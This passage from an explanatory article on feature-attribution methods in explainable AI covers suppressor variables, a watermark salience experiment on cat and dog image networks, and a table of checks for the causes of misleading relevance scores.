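Whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of relevance. Wilming and colleagues suggest that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Applied to one feature at a time, this rule also excludes features that clearly matter. In the earlier example with four clumps at the corners of a square, the two features are informative only in combination. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use a wider rule that also admits features linked to the class by construction. A still wider rule would count any feature that carries class information in combination with others. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth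 data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that x₂ becomes dependent on the class once x₁ is known, so suppressors would also qualify under this rule.

A high score can mislead people who act on it. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from a patient's weight measured with clothes on, and a second column records the weight of the clothes. Subtracting the clothes' weight improves the prediction. But a reader who sees a high score for clothing might conclude that heavy coats are linked to diabetes, or a patient might be advised, based on a counterfactual explanation, to wear something different. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues more generally that changing a suppressor, such as the clothes' weight, can alter the prediction but not the real outcome, so methods that score suppressors cannot answer causal questions.

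It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and recommends simulations that resemble the data in question. The effect is likely in images, because neighbouring pixels correlate and the background can show how bright the lighting is. Clark and colleagues placed simple block shapes on smooth random backgrounds, so that pixels outside a shape carried information about the noise underneath it. Of the 16 methods they tested, popular ones often did no better than random scores or an edge-detection filter.

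### Watermarks that score highly whether or not they matter

Suppressors get high scores because a model uses them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether some features get high scores simply because they stand out. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and trained image networks under three conditions:

- Informative: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
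- Uninformative: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- Absent: no training image had it.

In the second condition, the watermark is a kind of artificial feature, because the researchers added it without regard to the class. But it changes the values of the real pixels beneath it, so unlike a random column, it is not independent of the rest of the image.

The networks from the two conditions learned different things. AUROC, the performance measure, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Networks from the informative condition scored 0.92 on test images similar to their training images, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Networks from the uninformative condition scored about 0.89 on every test set.

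Clark and colleagues then applied five relevance methods to the same test images with and without the watermark, and divided the average pixel score in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. In all three conditions, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. Whether the watermark was present explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% or 3%. A person looking at a relevance map could therefore hardly tell whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue to the class.

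To find out why, they inverted the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The images contained the same information, and accuracy was about the same. But the watermark now lowered the score of its area in all three conditions with two of the methods, and in two of the conditions with integrated gradients.

The reference point probably explains the integrated gradients result. The method multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between its value and a reference value, usually 0. Under normal coding, 0 is black, so a watermark that brightens its pixels increases the multiplier even if the gradients stay the same. Under inverted coding, 0 is white, so the same watermark reduces the multiplier. The scores may be correct as comparisons with a black or a white image, but few readers would know what the comparison is. Two other methods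 gave the watermark a high score under both codings, as an edge filter did, and the reference point cannot explain that.

A second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results. Four of the five methods gave brightness higher scores in brighter images, whether or not brightness had indicated the class during training.

A network can respond to a watermark that carries no class information, and a score that is true to the model should then be above zero. Such a score therefore does not show that the method ignores the model. Clark and colleagues recognise that a network trained in the uninformative condition may respond to the watermark because it uses some of the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the others, which makes the watermark a suppressor. The network's performance is steady with and without the watermark,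 as expected if it had learned to do this, but also if it ignored the watermark.

Networks that had never seen the watermark probably responded to it as well. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on ordinary images to 0.87 when half of the images in each class had the watermark, so it must have changed some of their outputs. The watermark's relevance scores were also highest for these networks, and a method faithful to the model should report at least part of that relevance.

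The ratio could also be high without any overall effect because the researchers took the absolute value of each pixel's score. If one watermarked pixel raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the effects cancel out, but both pixels count as relevant. Since every test image exists in both versions, one could compare the network's outputs for each pair. If the output barely changes for pairs where the area's score doubles, the score reflects how the pixels look and is little evidence of the watermark's effect on the prediction.

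The result from inverting the colours is still the strongest evidence for salience, because recoding the colours adds no information about the class. The study covers one type of network, with every method at its default settings, so the size of the effect may differ with other networks or settings.

### Matching causes to checks

Several causes can act together. A near-surface crossing, for example, requires a response to the feature, and overfitting often supplies it.

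| Cause | What produces the score | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The model has learned a chance correlation | Shuffling the feature lowers accuracy on the training data but not on new data |
| Near-surface crossing | A small response carries the output across a threshold | Moving the threshold moves the scores to other patterns |
| Method error | The method gives a score although the output never responds | The score remains when the model receives a constant instead of the feature |
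| Suppression | The feature cancels noise in another feature | The feature is independent of the class but correlated with another feature, and retraining without it lowers accuracy on new data |
| Salience | The score follows the size or contrast of the feature's values | Recoding the values and retraining changes the score but not the accuracy |
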